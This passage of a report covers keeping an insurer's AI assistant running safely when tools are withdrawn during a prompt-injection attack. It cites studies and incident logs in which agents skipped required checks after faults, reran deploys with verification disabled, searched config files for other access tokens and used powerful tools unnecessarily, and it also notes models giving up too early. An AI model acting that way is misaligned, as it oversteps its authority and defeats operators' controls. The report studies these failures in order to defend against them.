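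**Wrong answers are a bigger problem than missing ones.** *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models made unsupported claims in three-question conversations about law, medicine, research and programming. Without web search, the average rate was 60.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 53.8% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched on. With search, the rates fell to 30.2% and 38.2%. But Opus 4.5 did slightly worse with search on programming, as did GPT-5.2 on law. More capable models made fewer unsupported claims, so today's models should do better than these two.

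Fan and colleagues also found that models often declined questions about artworks and papers that didn't exist, but tended to guess about real but obscure ones. An insurer's terms are real and obscure, and the model may have been trained on an old version from the website, so its guesses could sound convincing.

A reviewed copy doesn't remove this problem. In *MMEnterprise-Bench* (2026), a test on workplace records, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest overall accuracy but handled only 65.5% of the unanswerable questions correctly, compared with 87.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. At those rates, if the insurer's assistant received 50 questions an hour that the reviewed copy doesn't cover, GPT-5.6 Sol would answer about 17 that it shouldn't, and Gemini 3.8 Flash about 6. The best model for normal operation may therefore be a worse choice for level 2.

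In tests by Zheng and colleagues, 62.4% of answers to single-document questions were correct with a plain keyword index, compared with 46.1% with a basic vector index. The insurer can apparently use simple, quickly built search software for its emergency copy. Databricks improved average accuracy by 16.1% in relative terms when it converted the bulletins to a structured format with its own product, so the assistant may answer badly if the copy loses its tables in conversion.

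Staff can also give the model a reviewed document by hand. In *VELD-QA* (2026), a test on long documents, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.8 to 4.3 percentage points higher with the whole document than with the three best pages found by a search. The gain was larger for documents of up to 100 pages. Five of the nine models did worse with the whole document, and even the best did better with only the relevant pages. An employee who knows the policy booklet should therefore attach only the relevant pages. Otherwise, they can attach the whole booklet if the model is strong.

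### How closely the tests resemble company questions

Many public tests leave out some of the difficulty of company work. Zheng and colleagues point out that test designers often write documents around a planned answer, so every fact the model needs appears in the text. Real company documents leave out what colleagues already know. For example, a report may state that an engineer worked on a component without naming the project it belongs to. Databricks criticizes *GDPval*, a well-known test of office tasks, for leaving out the work of finding the right files, since it supplies fewer than two per task on average.

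Unlike most company documents, the insurer's help articles were written to answer questions, so most of its general questions are probably like the first row of the table. A question about why one garage is allowed to replace a windscreen and another isn't is more like the third row, because the answer may depend on a contract that no article mentions.

None of these tests used insurance customers, and the Treasury questions require more calculation than help desk questions do. The very low scores without documents should carry over to any private collection, because its contents weren't in the model's training data. The scores with documents are much less likely to carry over. The insurer can measure its own by running a sample of last month's questions through the assistant once with normal retrieval, once with the reviewed copy and once with no retrieval.

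### What the assistant should do at levels 2 and 3

At these levels the assistant works from older or fewer documents, and customers can't tell unless someone points it out. The error rates above suggest that the assistant should give the date of its information, decline questions that need current records, and tell customers how to reach a person.

| A customer asks | Level 2: read-only | Level 3: approved answers only |
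|---|---|---|
| How do I file a claim? | Answers from the reviewed copy, with its date | Shows the approved answer, with its date |
| What is the status of my claim? | Gives the live status and the time of the lookup | Declines and gives the claims team's number |
| Does my policy cover this fence? | Explains the general wording, with its date, and refers the decision to staff | Shows the approved wording and the number |
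| Which roads can your tow trucks reach tonight? | Declines and gives the emergency number | Declines and gives the emergency number |

Ordinary software should apply these rules wherever possible. A model may leave out the date or invent one, so the software adds it below each answer. If the search finds no good match, the software sends a fixed reply with the telephone number without passing the question to the model. The insurer can trigger this reply more often by removing pages that go out of date quickly, such as storm notices and price lists, from the reviewed copy. Some poor matches will still reach the model, because search software can usually find something that looks relevant.

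Level 2 also combines an old copy with live records. The two can conflict, and models handle such conflicts badly. In *MMEnterprise-Bench*, with ten records retrieved, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 67.5% of simple extraction questions but only 32.5% of questions in which records conflicted over time. The copy might state that claims take five days while the customer's record gives a date two weeks away. The software should show the record's date separately, exactly as the lookup returned it, so that the model doesn't have to choose between them.

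### Asana's connector outage in June 2025

Asana, which makes project management software, withdrew a connector because of a flaw that exposed data. The flaw was unrelated to prompt injection, but the effect on customers was much the same as it would be during an attack.

On 1 May 2025, Asana released a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect assistants to outside data and tools. The server let products such as ChatGPT and Copilot query a customer's work data, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*. Asana's *MCP Server* page described it as an experimental beta that customers used at their own risk.

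On 4 June, Asana found that the server didn't fully enforce its access controls. Users might have been able to see other organisations' tasks, comments and files. Asana estimated that about 1,000 customers were affected, according to Nudge Security. UpGuard (2025) quotes Asana as saying that no hack was involved, and reports no sign that anybody had viewed the exposed data.

Asana told customers that it took the server down as soon as it found the flaw. IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), a copy of Asana's status posts, shows the server as unavailable from 17:51 on 5 June to 16:51 on 17 June, almost 12 days. For most of that time, Asana described the outage in its posts as maintenance. It first mentioned a bug there on 16 June, the day it notified the affected customers.

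Asana said it repaired the code promptly, so the repair probably accounts for only part of the 12 days. An organisation that withdraws a connector should plan for days without it, even if the fix takes hours. The insurer might find staff to handle 80 extra contacts an hour for one afternoon, but it would need a different rota to do so for 12 days.

Customers lost the assistant's link to Asana but could still use Asana itself. In *API Access Revoked*, an undated forum post that appears to come from the same outage, Ngoroth reports that an agent could no longer use the MCP tools, although direct requests with a personal access token still worked. Those requests kept some work going and avoided the faulty server. During an injection attack, they could have let a hijacked agent keep accessing data, so an operator who disables a connector should check for other tokens that reach the same data.

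Switching off the server also did not remove data that had already passed through it. Asana asked customers to review the data they had obtained and delete anything that belonged to another organisation. In SANS NewsBites' *Experimental MCP Server Exposed Asana Data* (2025), the security specialist Lee Neely advised customers to check summaries and answers that AI tools had written from the data.

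When the server came back online, customers had to reconnect by hand because Asana had reset every connection, so each could decide when to restore access. Customers may also want to disconnect before a supplier does. Under Asana's current instructions, customers on its enterprise plans can block MCP connections themselves, but those on other plans have to ask Asana's support team to block the older beta version. An operator should find out before an attack whether it can block a connector itself, because one that only the supplier can block may stay on until somebody answers the request.

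## What agents do when a tool or a security check becomes unavailable

When a component becomes unavailable, ordinary software usually stops with an error, but an assistant that plans its own steps may look for another way to finish the job. The new route may skip a check that the old one included.

Suppose the insurer is at level 1 (one tool or source off), and the analyst has switched off the shared document store because of the garage's poisoned price list. The store also holds the list of approved garages, which the assistant must check before it emails a customer's details to a repair firm. A customer reports a broken windscreen. The assistant can't open the list, so it searches the web, picks a nearby garage and sends the email. The customer gets a quick answer, but their details have gone to an unapproved firm because of the operator's own restriction, without any request from an attacker.

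The danger is greatest at level 1, where most tools stay on. At level 2 (read-only), the assistant can't complete the workaround because it has no email tool.

### Detours in ordinary use

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes agent incidents from the company's internal log. In one, a command to deploy software failed a preliminary check, and the agent reran it with an option that skips verification. In another, an agent got a login error and searched configuration files for other access tokens instead of asking for permission.

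*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measured similar behavior in 11 models. Each of its 544 simulated tasks came with three narrow tools and three more powerful ones. Any of these tools could do the job, but the narrow ones returned temporary errors, such as a lost connection. Six of the models used a powerful tool before trying all three narrow ones in more than 30% of tasks.

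GPT-5.2 used powerful tools unnecessarily in under 10% of tasks, mostly after repeated failures. It did so 5 times before trying any narrow tool, 13 times after trying one and 35 times after trying two. Written instructions to prefer narrow tools helped, but less once the failures began. Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably help. It cut one Qwen model's score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's unnecessary use of powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

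### How often agents lose a required check

In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents keep required protections when something breaks. They gave seven models 12 kinds of task, each of which required a protective step first: copying a file before changing it, scanning and authorising a file before uploading it, or validating access before querying a database.

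The 756 runs took place under three conditions. In healthy runs everything worked, in random-fault runs the researchers made tools fail at random, and in targeted-fault runs they made the protection service fail. An attacker could cause a targeted fault without sending the agent any text, for example by using up a request quota that the scanning service shares with other programs. Ma and colleagues judged each run by the actual files, uploads and queries rather than by what the agent reported.

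| Condition | Runs that lost protection | Lost it after a fault | All other losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 33.5% | – | 33.5% |
| Random faults | 37.2% | 3.6% | 33.6% |
| Targeted faults | 49.4% | 16.5% | 32.9% |

The last column, calculated by subtraction, shows why the healthy runs matter. In about a third of runs under every condition, agents lost the protection for reasons other than recovery from a fault. Faults account for only about a third of the losses in the 49.4% figure, and the rest would happen without a fault. A degraded mode can't preserve a check that the agent was already skipping, so the insurer needs to enforce its checks at level 0 too.

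Agents dropped the protection after a fault in 50 runs and still completed the task in 39 of them. A manager who counts only finished tasks would score those 39 runs as successes, so Ma and colleagues also count protected completions, meaning tasks finished without any loss of protection.

Targeted faults affected some models much more than others. Compared with healthy runs, they raised the rate of lost protection by 58.3 percentage points for Qwen Plus, 27.8 for GPT-4o mini and 22.2 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The other four models showed no clear increase, but that did not always mean they worked with protection. DeepSeek Flash kept its protections in all 36 targeted-fault runs. GPT-4.1 mini also never dropped a protection after a fault, but it had worked without protection from the start in 25 of 36 runs and had no protected completions.

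In a second experiment, with four models and 1,296 runs, Ma and colleagues varied the fault and what the agent learned about it:

- **Repeated failures** made DeepSeek V4 Pro much worse. It dropped the protection in 7 of 36 runs when the service could fail once, 16 when it could fail twice and 20 when it could fail three times. Qwen Plus showed no such pattern.
- **The wording of the error** made little difference. Agents dropped the protection in 30% of runs after a message of explicit failure, 31% after "incomplete" and 34% after "unknown".
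- **Signed evidence** of the protection's true status helped DeepSeek Flash but not GPT-4o mini. In 68 runs, agents went on planning unprotected operations after a genuine notice that the protection was missing.

When an operator switches off a tool, every attempt by the assistant to use it fails, so the DeepSeek V4 Pro result is especially concerning for a degraded mode.

### Attaching the condition to the effect

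Ma and colleagues' defence, ARGUS, lets the agent change its route but not the conditions on what it finally does. It works in four steps, which would apply to the windscreen claim as follows:

1. **Attach the condition to the effect.** The rule is that customer details may go only to an approved garage. It covers sending the details by any tool, so a new plan can't leave it behind.
2. **Tie the evidence to the resource.** A successful check counts only for the garage, address and message that it covered. If any of these changes, the agent needs a new check. Merely having called the checking tool counts for nothing.
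3. **Try the new plan in isolation.** The agent can submit another sequence of steps, which the software runs on copies of the files and records. It rejects the plan if any step would break a condition. Copying a file before editing it passes, for example, while copying it afterwards fails, because the original is already gone.
4. **Recheck at execution.** Approval of a plan works once and lapses if the relevant records or permissions have changed. Immediately before each real action, the software checks the conditions again.

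The last step is important when an operator changes level in the middle of a task. If the insurer's analyst orders level 2 one second after the software approves a plan, the plan should fail. Ma and colleagues ran 448 scripted cases without a language model, half on each of two versions of the software. In 112 of the cases for each version, the agent's authority was out of date by the time of the final action. The version that relied on the permissions from the start of the session stopped none of those actions, and the version that looked up the permissions again stopped all of them.

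### Blocking compared with guided recovery

Enforcement can leave work unfinished, so Ma and colleagues compared three arrangements in 864 further runs with four models. The first had no defence. The second blocked any action whose conditions were unmet and returned a generic refusal. The third used the same block and gave the agent trusted guidance on how to recover. All three offered the same tools, including safe alternatives. In the faulted runs, the first three calls to the protection service failed.

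All 97 losses of protection occurred with undefended agents, and none occurred in the 576 runs scheduled with either form of enforcement. As Ma and colleagues point out, a correctly built block should give exactly this result, so the amount of work the agents still finished is more interesting.

Without a defence, Qwen Plus finished 30 of 36 tasks in the faulted runs, but only 7 with their protections intact. Adding guidance to blocking raised the number of tasks finished with protections intact from 9 of 35 to 21 of 33 for GPT-4o mini, and from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35 for DeepSeek Flash. Qwen Plus gained less, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was already close to perfect with blocking alone. The improvement for GPT-4o mini is less certain than it looks, because its confidence interval reaches zero.

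The guidance seems to have mattered more than the trial of plans in isolation. The software accepted only 23 plans in the whole comparison, and the agents carried out 21 of them. An insurer could therefore build the block and the guidance first, and might never need the trial.

These results come from faults that the researchers injected into a test environment, with no live attacker. Several of the models are old (GPT-4o mini dates from 2024). The enforcement also covers only the tools registered with it, so an email route that the insurer forgot to register would remain open.

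Guidance helped less in a customer service test. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, put a rule checker in front of five small Qwen models that served simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a telephone company. When refusals included the broken rule and a hint, the agents corrected 48 blocked actions, up from 34. Overall task success rose only from 68.9% to 70.9%, and for the largest model it fell from 75.9% to 71.2%. The gain was probably smaller than in Ma and colleagues' study partly because the faults there affected the protection that each task needed, whereas many customer service tasks never trigger a refusal.

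The content of the guidance also matters. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) tested two small models on 50 text-based games. Messages that gave the location of the error, the value found there and the permitted alternatives raised their success rates by 44 and 42 percentage points. Without the list of alternatives, the messages did little better than the raw error.

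### Redirecting a hijacked agent with AgentVisor

The agents in Ma and colleagues' tests were trying to do what the user wanted. An agent that has read hostile text may also be pursuing the attacker's task. In *AgentVisor*, Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to bring such agents back to the user's request.

A second language model, the visor, reviews each tool call before it runs. Its input includes the operator's instructions, the user's request and a short record of earlier calls, but not the documents or web pages the agent has read, so text hidden in them can't reach the visor directly. The visor checks whether the tool suits the assistant's role, whether the call serves the user's request, and whether details such as the recipient match what the user specified.

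If a call fails, the agent receives an error message with five parts:

| Part of the message | What it could contain after the garage estimate attack |
|---|---|
| Type of failure | The call does not serve the user's request |
| Rule broken | No sending of other customers' data |
| Reason | The user asked only about a repair estimate |
| Constraints | Do not email anyone; use only this customer's record |
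| Permitted goal | Explain the estimate to the customer |

The agent then revises its call once. With GPT-4o as the agent, the most effective of seven indirect attacks succeeded 45.1% of the time without a defence and 0.7% with AgentVisor. Under that attack, AgentVisor raised the share of users' tasks completed from 57.7% to 63.8%. Under the simplest attack, which rarely succeeded even without a defence, it lowered that share from 76.2% to 65.2%.

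Ying and colleagues also tested a version that blocked bad calls without sending the message. Under indirect attacks, agents completed 13.3% of users' tasks in this version, compared with 66.7% when they received the message and could try again. Guidance helped more here than in the other tests, probably because the attack led agents to make a bad call during most tasks.

AgentVisor runs the revised call without a second review, which is a serious weakness for an insurer under attack because a hijacked agent could answer the error message with another harmful call. The system in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) avoids this by sending each revised action back to the checker until the checker approves or refuses it, or the system reaches a limit on attempts. AgentVisor's checker is also a language model that can make mistakes, and it was tested mostly on fixed, handwritten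 attacks. The insurer could use AgentVisor's error message but should let ordinary software decide what to block.

*MetaPermit* (2026) reports that in 70 attack cases, giving the agent the reason for a refusal led to no successful attacks. Agents then finished the user's task in half of the cases, more often than after a generic or silent refusal. A detailed refusal could in principle help a hijacked agent find a way round the rule, but the block stayed in force whatever the agent did with the explanation. Even so, the insurer should pass any conversation that it knows contains hostile text to staff. Guidance is more useful in other conversations, where the assistant has only lost a tool.

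### Newer models may give up too early

In *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security*, Retinraj (2026) studied a different kind of failure in current models, in which an agent's request to send an invoice, open a support ticket or charge a payment times out. The action may have gone through, may have failed or may still be under way. This can easily happen if an operator withdraws a tool while the assistant is using it.

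In 5,760 simulated runs, none of the GPT and Claude models proposed an unauthorised action, even when the error message contained malicious advice. However, the GPT models often did too little. When the first request had never gone through, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna completed the job correctly in only 39 of 576 runs. They were told to produce "exactly one" result and apparently took this to rule out a second attempt.

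With two extra sentences, the agents succeeded in all 576 runs. One sentence explained that "exactly one" referred to the final result, not the number of attempts. The other gave a procedure: check the status of the first request, wait if it is still running, retry with the same reference number if it never happened, and stop if it did. In a separate test, the agents succeeded in 276 of 288 runs with only the explanation and in all 288 with only the procedure.

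The receiving system can use the reference number to recognise a duplicate only if it reserves the number as soon as the first request arrives. In a simulated system that didn't, a retry could go through before the delayed original, and the customer would pay twice. The insurer should ask its bank and software suppliers whether their systems reserve the number immediately.

Retinraj didn't test what happens when a security check fails, so these results don't show that current models no longer have the problem that Ma and colleagues found. They also suggest a second problem, that a cautious model may fail to order a tow truck because nobody told it that it could try again.

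### Two rules for withdrawing a tool

The first rule is never to disable a check while the action it guards stays on. Before an attack, the insurer lists each check with the action that depends on it, and the switch for the check controls both.

| If this becomes unavailable | The insurer also blocks | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| List of approved garages | Email to repair firms | The same email, if the executor has its own reviewed copy of the list |
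| Customer login | Claim lookup | General questions |
| Check of a payee's account | Payments | Claim lookup, while staff verify the account |
| Scanner for uploaded files | The assistant's reading of uploads | Claims without uploads, while staff read the files |

The rule also applies to checks that fail on their own. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* explains that if the filter on its Azure OpenAI service is down or too slow, the request still completes unfiltered and the response includes an error notice. This keeps a service running through an ordinary fault, but it is dangerous during an attack because an attacker may be able to overload a check on purpose, as Zhou and colleagues did with theirs. The insurer's software should look for the notice and, if it finds one, treat the check as failed.

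The second rule is to tell the agent what it may still do. For the windscreen claim, the refusal could state that repair emails are off, that the assistant may record the customer's location and pass the claim to the urgent queue, and that it should not look for another garage. The insurer should write these messages in advance and have the executor insert them, so no text from a suspicious document can end up in them. The insurer must also keep each message accurate at every level, because one that lists email as available at level 2 would send the assistant back to a tool that is off.

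Some agents will keep trying after they are blocked. When a safety check blocks an action in Anthropic's Claude Code, the software returns the refusal to the agent with an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks a person to decide. The insurer could use the same limit of three refusals in a row, then move the customer to the staff queue with a note of what the assistant was trying to do.

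## Moving essential work to people and simpler systems

When the insurer restricts its assistant, customers keep calling. At level 2 (read-only), the assistant can't open a claim file or order a tow truck, so a person or a simpler program has to do these tasks. The insurer has five main fallbacks, which it can combine.

| Fallback | How soon it helps | How much it can carry | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|
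| The assistant drafts and a person acts | Within minutes, if staff have practised | As many drafts as staff can check | A hurried reader passes on the attacker's text |
| Scripted menus and fixed answers | At once, if already built | Almost any number of contacts | Customers with unusual problems get stuck |
| Forms | At once, if already built | Almost any number coming in, but staff still have to process them | An urgent claim sits unread |
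| A different model | Within minutes | As much as the usual assistant | The same hostile text works again |
| Full handover to staff | As soon as somebody is free | 220 contacts an hour, for this insurer | Long queues, and callers who deceive hurried staff |

The table is based on reasoning rather than experiment. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends standard fallback modes and activating alternative systems, but it doesn't compare them.

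The simplest systems can take the most work off staff. A web page behind the customer's login can show the status of a claim without any model. Suppose that in a peak hour with 600 contacts, this page handles the 120 status lookups that the assistant normally resolves, and fixed answers settle half of the 360 general questions. Then 300 of the contacts would not reach a person, even if the assistant is off.

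Forms need more care because whatever a customer types into one is untrusted text. A hostile instruction could remain in a stored form until the assistant resumes reading forms. Fixed choices, such as a list of damage types, avoid most of this risk. Forms are also poorly suited to urgent claims, because it may be an hour before anyone reads them.

### Why a different model doesn't contain the attack

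Switching to another supplier's model is a normal response to an outage, but during an attack it changes only step two, in which the model follows the planted text. The switch is tempting because customers barely notice it, but the new model still reads the garage's document and can still look up customers and send email. If it takes over existing conversations, it also receives any hostile text already in them.

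The new model may be harder to fool, but switching to it doesn't contain the attack. Suppose it follows a planted instruction only 1% of the time. If the 30 conversations that retrieved the hostile price list continued on the new model, there would be a 26% chance that it followed the instruction in at least one of them, assuming the conversations are independent. An attacker who notices the change can also revise the text, which often worked even against the most resistant model that Chen and colleagues tested.

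The Coalition for Secure AI lists rolling back to an earlier model as a containment measure. That makes sense if somebody has tampered with the model itself, but it does nothing about an instruction injected through a document. An older model also often resists injection less well than its successor.

A second model is useful if it has fewer permissions than the first. A model that has no tools and can only choose among approved answers is a reasonable level 3. The containment here comes from the lack of tools, so the original model would work just as well under the same restrictions.

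### Why people approve too much

The insurer could instead leave the write tools on and have a person approve every call. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance recommends that a person approve actions that have a high impact or are hard to reverse, and that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions those are. It warns that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, but it sets no limit on how many requests one person should review.

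Staff are under pressure to rush approvals because checking each one properly can take as long as handling the claims themselves. In a peak hour the assistant normally resolves 30 urgent claims. Each needs at least two write actions, one to open the claim file and one to send a request to a repair firm, so staff would receive at least 60 approval requests. At one minute each, 60 requests would take one person an hour, whereas handling the 30 claims from scratch in that time takes three people. But a proper check means reading the customer's message, opening the record and comparing the details. If that takes three minutes, the approvals also need three people and save no staff time.

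The available evidence suggests that people do check less than they should:

- **Routine requests.** Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests were presumably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but it does show how rarely a reviewer has a reason to refuse.
- **Missed errors.** Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, cite a test in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were wrong. People who read the answers overlooked the errors 39% of the time. Hostile actions would be much rarer than that, and reviewers are probably less alert to something they almost never see.
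- **Deliberate flooding.** In September 2022 an attacker who had a contractor's password for Uber triggered one login approval request after another. According to Uber, the contractor refused at first and eventually accepted one. The simulation that Aljumaily describes had the same weakness.

None of this evidence comes from staff approving an assistant's actions during an attack, so the share of hostile requests that would get through at the insurer is unknown.

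Having the assistant draft and a person act is safer than having a person approve the assistant's actions, provided the person actually carries out the task themselves. The employee reads the draft as text, opens the ordinary claim system, and takes the recipient and account number from the company's own records. If the draft contains the attacker's account number, it does no harm unless somebody copies it, whereas with an "approve" button that number is already filled in.

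Staff don't accept every reply a language model drafts for them. *Generative AI at Work* (2023) followed 5,172 customer support agents at a business software company, some of whom received suggested replies from a model. Those agents used 38% of the suggestions on average, but they used more of them as the months went by. Resolution rates and customer ratings fell slightly for the most skilled of them. One explanation in the study is that these agents followed suggestions because it was quicker than working out their own replies.

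The insurer should reserve human approval for a few important actions and have ordinary software reject anything outside fixed limits before a person sees it. It should also cap the number of requests. If the queue suddenly doubles, the insurer should stop the tool, because the surge may be part of the attack.

### How many people the insurer needs

The insurer has 22 people taking contacts. A contact takes six minutes on average, so each person handles 10 an hour and the team handles 220. The next table compares that capacity with the peak-hour workload from the preparation stage. The last column assumes that staff answer in order of arrival.

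| Situation | Contacts for staff per hour | Growth of the backlog per hour | Time until new callers wait over ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 180 | None | – |
| Level 2 | 260 | 40 | 55 minutes |
| Level 3 | At least 380 | At least 160 | 14 minutes or less |
| Level 4, with the status page and fixed answers | 300 | 80 | 28 minutes |
| Level 4 alone | 600 | 380 | 6 minutes |

At Level 3, the assistant can no longer do status lookups, so staff have to handle all 180 of them unless the insurer has built the status page.

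The insurer would need 26 people to stop the backlog from growing at level 2. With 22, 120 customers are waiting after three hours at that level. Normal operation has spare capacity for 40 contacts an hour, so clearing the backlog takes three hours after the assistant returns.

The insurer doesn't have to answer everybody quickly, though. Its minimum service level covers urgent claims, of which there are 60 an hour. Those need six people's time. If every employee who finishes a contact takes the next urgent claim before anything else, the average wait for an urgent caller is:

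1 ÷ (220 − 60) hour ≈ 22 seconds

This holds even with all 22 people constantly busy. Somebody finishes a contact about every 16 seconds, and the next free person takes an urgent caller. The average wait is a little longer than 16 seconds because another urgent caller is sometimes ahead. About 7% of urgent callers would wait more than a minute, and practically none would wait ten minutes.

This result does not depend on the size of the ordinary queue, so it also applies at level 4. Other customers wait longer, however. After three hours at level 2, a new caller with a general question would wait about 45 minutes, compared with 33 if everyone waited in one line.

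### What the calculation assumes

The formula comes from a standard queueing model with these assumptions:

- Urgent claims arrive at random, independently of one another, at a steady 60 an hour.
- Handling times vary at random around six minutes (in the model, they follow an exponential distribution), and urgent claims take no longer than others.
- All 22 people can handle an urgent claim, and they finish their current contact first.
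- Urgent callers don't hang up.
- Something identifies the urgent contacts as they arrive.

The first two are the most doubtful. A storm brings claims in bursts, and an employee who has to phone a tow company may need 12 minutes. Urgent claims would then occupy 12 people instead of six. The other ten could take only 100 of the 200 remaining contacts at level 2, so the backlog would grow by 100 an hour instead of 40. Urgent callers would still get through quickly, but with a much smaller margin.

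Setting aside exactly six people for urgent claims would be a mistake. Six people can handle 60 claims an hour only if they are never idle, but claims arrive at random, so the six will sometimes be idle. Claims that arrive in a cluster then form a queue that never reliably clears. The calculation works because all 22 people share the urgent work.

The last assumption matters most. If nothing replaces the assistant's priority tags, urgent callers wait in the same line as everyone else. A driver who calls 55 minutes after the switch waits ten minutes, and half an hour later the insurer has exceeded its limit for an interruption. At level 4, it exceeds the limit after about 36 minutes. The same 22 people, with the same workload, can meet the insurer's promise if a website button and a phone menu option replace the tags.

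These replacements don't have to be accurate. Even if queue-jumpers push the urgent queue to 114 an hour, the average wait rises to only 34 seconds. To fill the team's capacity, an attacker using the button would need to add about 160 false claims an hour to the real ones. The insurer can make that harder by asking for a policy number, as long as a caller in danger can get through without one.

### What the Italian ban on ChatGPT showed

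Few studies measure what happens when people suddenly lose a language model. The earliest ones examined Italy, where the data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns from 1 April 2023 until late that month.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared more than 8,000 GitHub programmers in Italy, Austria and France. They reported that, for Italian programmers with a listed employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a new software version on a given day fell by around 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. That chance was only 2.4% to begin with, and broader measures of output showed no significant change.

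Their 2024 paper, which replaced this version, covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and looked at four working days before and after the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant overall effect on the amount or quality of output, but users became about a third less likely to close an issue (a reported bug or request). Less experienced users became slightly more productive for a couple of days. The widely repeated 50% figure is therefore out of date, and an operator shouldn't use it to estimate the effect of a restriction.

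*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) studied the same ban over 16 weeks, with eight before it, four during it and four after. It compared 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal. Losing ChatGPT reduced coding activity by 6.4% and the use of new programming languages by 8.4%. The two results may differ because a loss takes time to show up in software projects, in which case a short test of a degraded mode would understate the harm of a long one. But the studies also used different measures and comparison countries, so duration may not be the reason.

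Both studies average over everyone, including people who never used ChatGPT. If only a quarter of the programmers had relied on it, a 6.4% average fall would mean a fall of about 26% for those who did. Italian programmers could still use GitHub's own coding assistant, and some got around the ban. The insurer's customers can't get around a restriction, and the stranded driver can't wait for it to be lifted.

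### What later outages showed

In *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) studied stock trading during ChatGPT outages. According to SMU, the Singapore university where two of them work, trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6% lower during eight major outages between February and August 2023. The result suggests that some investors traded less without the tool, but it can't show whether any necessary work stopped.

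A more recent study, Wu (2026) in *AIDA*, separates two kinds of dependence that matter for the insurer. It compiled 5,868 outages at 30 providers of AI and related services in 2025 and 2026, and compared them with the activity of automated traders on Ethereum, a public blockchain. These traders write programs that look for profitable trades and then run without supervision. On the day of an eight-hour AI outage, the number of traders releasing new programs fell to 67% of the usual level (95% confidence interval 49% to 92%). It was 66% two days later and seemed to rebound the day after that. Over the four days, releases were down by about 15%, though the interval runs from almost no change to a 31% drop.

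Outages didn't affect trading programs that were already running, even though people had used AI to build them. One common kind of trade continued at 99% of its usual rate. Wu explains that these programs make decisions without a language model because a call to one takes seconds, too long for a program competing to trade.

The insurer can apply the same distinction to each of its fallbacks. A menu written last month with a model's help will work during an attack, but one that calls the model to interpret each answer will fail along with the assistant. The comparison ends there, because delaying a new trading program by three days doesn't harm anyone the way delaying a tow truck does.

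*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is a diary study of ten frequent users in South Korea, most of them students, who gave up language models for four working days. They put off or dropped tasks, accepted lower quality in their writing, and underestimated how long work would take. Several disliked asking other people for help because they feared being a burden. Some, though, found that they understood their work better.

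Ten volunteers are too few to show how common these reactions are, but their responses suggest what a manager should look for. Staff who quietly postpone difficult claims can make the figures for completed work look normal for a few hours, and a new employee who doesn't want to bother a colleague may guess instead of asking.

All these studies are about tools that were unavailable. None involved an attacker, an assistant that customers depended on, or staff who had to take over its work immediately. They give reasonable evidence that losing a model reduces some kinds of output, but very little evidence about how much of an essential workflow a company would keep running.

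### Whether staff can still take the work back

The best evidence on skill comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, access to suggested replies helped agents resolve 15% more problems per hour. When the software failed, agents who had used it still performed better than before they had it, apparently because they had learned from the suggestions. The benefit was larger for those who had used it longer.

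This is encouraging for an insurer whose staff handle contacts every day, but much less so for one whose assistant works alone, because those agents kept talking to customers throughout. The tool also dates from 2020 and 2021, when models could do less of the job. Oh and colleagues report the opposite effect in people who had handed over whole tasks. One participant, a junior developer, felt unable to find a bug without help. Another, a student, had never done a coding assignment without ChatGPT and doubted that it was possible.

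The insurer's staff normally take half of the urgent claims, so they stay in practice. If the assistant took all 60, the team could quickly lose the skill through turnover, even if nobody forgot anything. *Generative AI at Work* cites an industry estimate that 60% of contact centre agents leave each year. At that rate, most of the team might never have handled an urgent claim after one year.

Replacements also work more slowly at first. Agents in the study who never had the tool resolved about 1.8 problems an hour when they started and about 2.5 after eight to ten months. At that ratio, a newcomer at the insurer would handle about seven contacts an hour instead of 10. Covering the 40 extra contacts at level 2 would take six newcomers or four experienced people.

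Experienced staff may slow down too if they use the assistant. If the restriction removes their suggested replies and they lose the full 15% gain, the team's capacity would fall from 220 contacts an hour to about 191. The backlog at level 2 would then grow by 69 an hour instead of 40, although urgent callers would still wait only about 27 seconds. Less skilled staff would probably slow down the most. In *Generative AI at Work*, the least skilled agents gained 36% and the most skilled gained nothing. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a randomised experiment at the online retailer Alibaba, also found the largest gains among lower performers. The tool in that experiment made chats faster and better rated but may not have resolved more problems, so losing such a tool may slow chats more than it reduces the number of problems resolved.

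None of these studies reports how many people companies have kept, so each organisation has to work out its own number. The insurer should count only the people on its payroll who are on shift at the peak hour, have their own login to the claim system, know how to reach a repair firm and have recently handled an urgent claim without help. To keep staff in practice, it can give every employee a few urgent claims to complete by hand each month.

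### DPD's partial withdrawal in January 2024

The parcel company DPD gave an early public example of removing only the AI from a service. In January 2024, a customer in Britain looking for a missing parcel got its chatbot to swear and to write a poem about how bad the company was. DPD told the press that an error had followed a system update the day before, and that it had immediately disabled the AI part of the chat. DPD also had human customer service, so customers could still get help.

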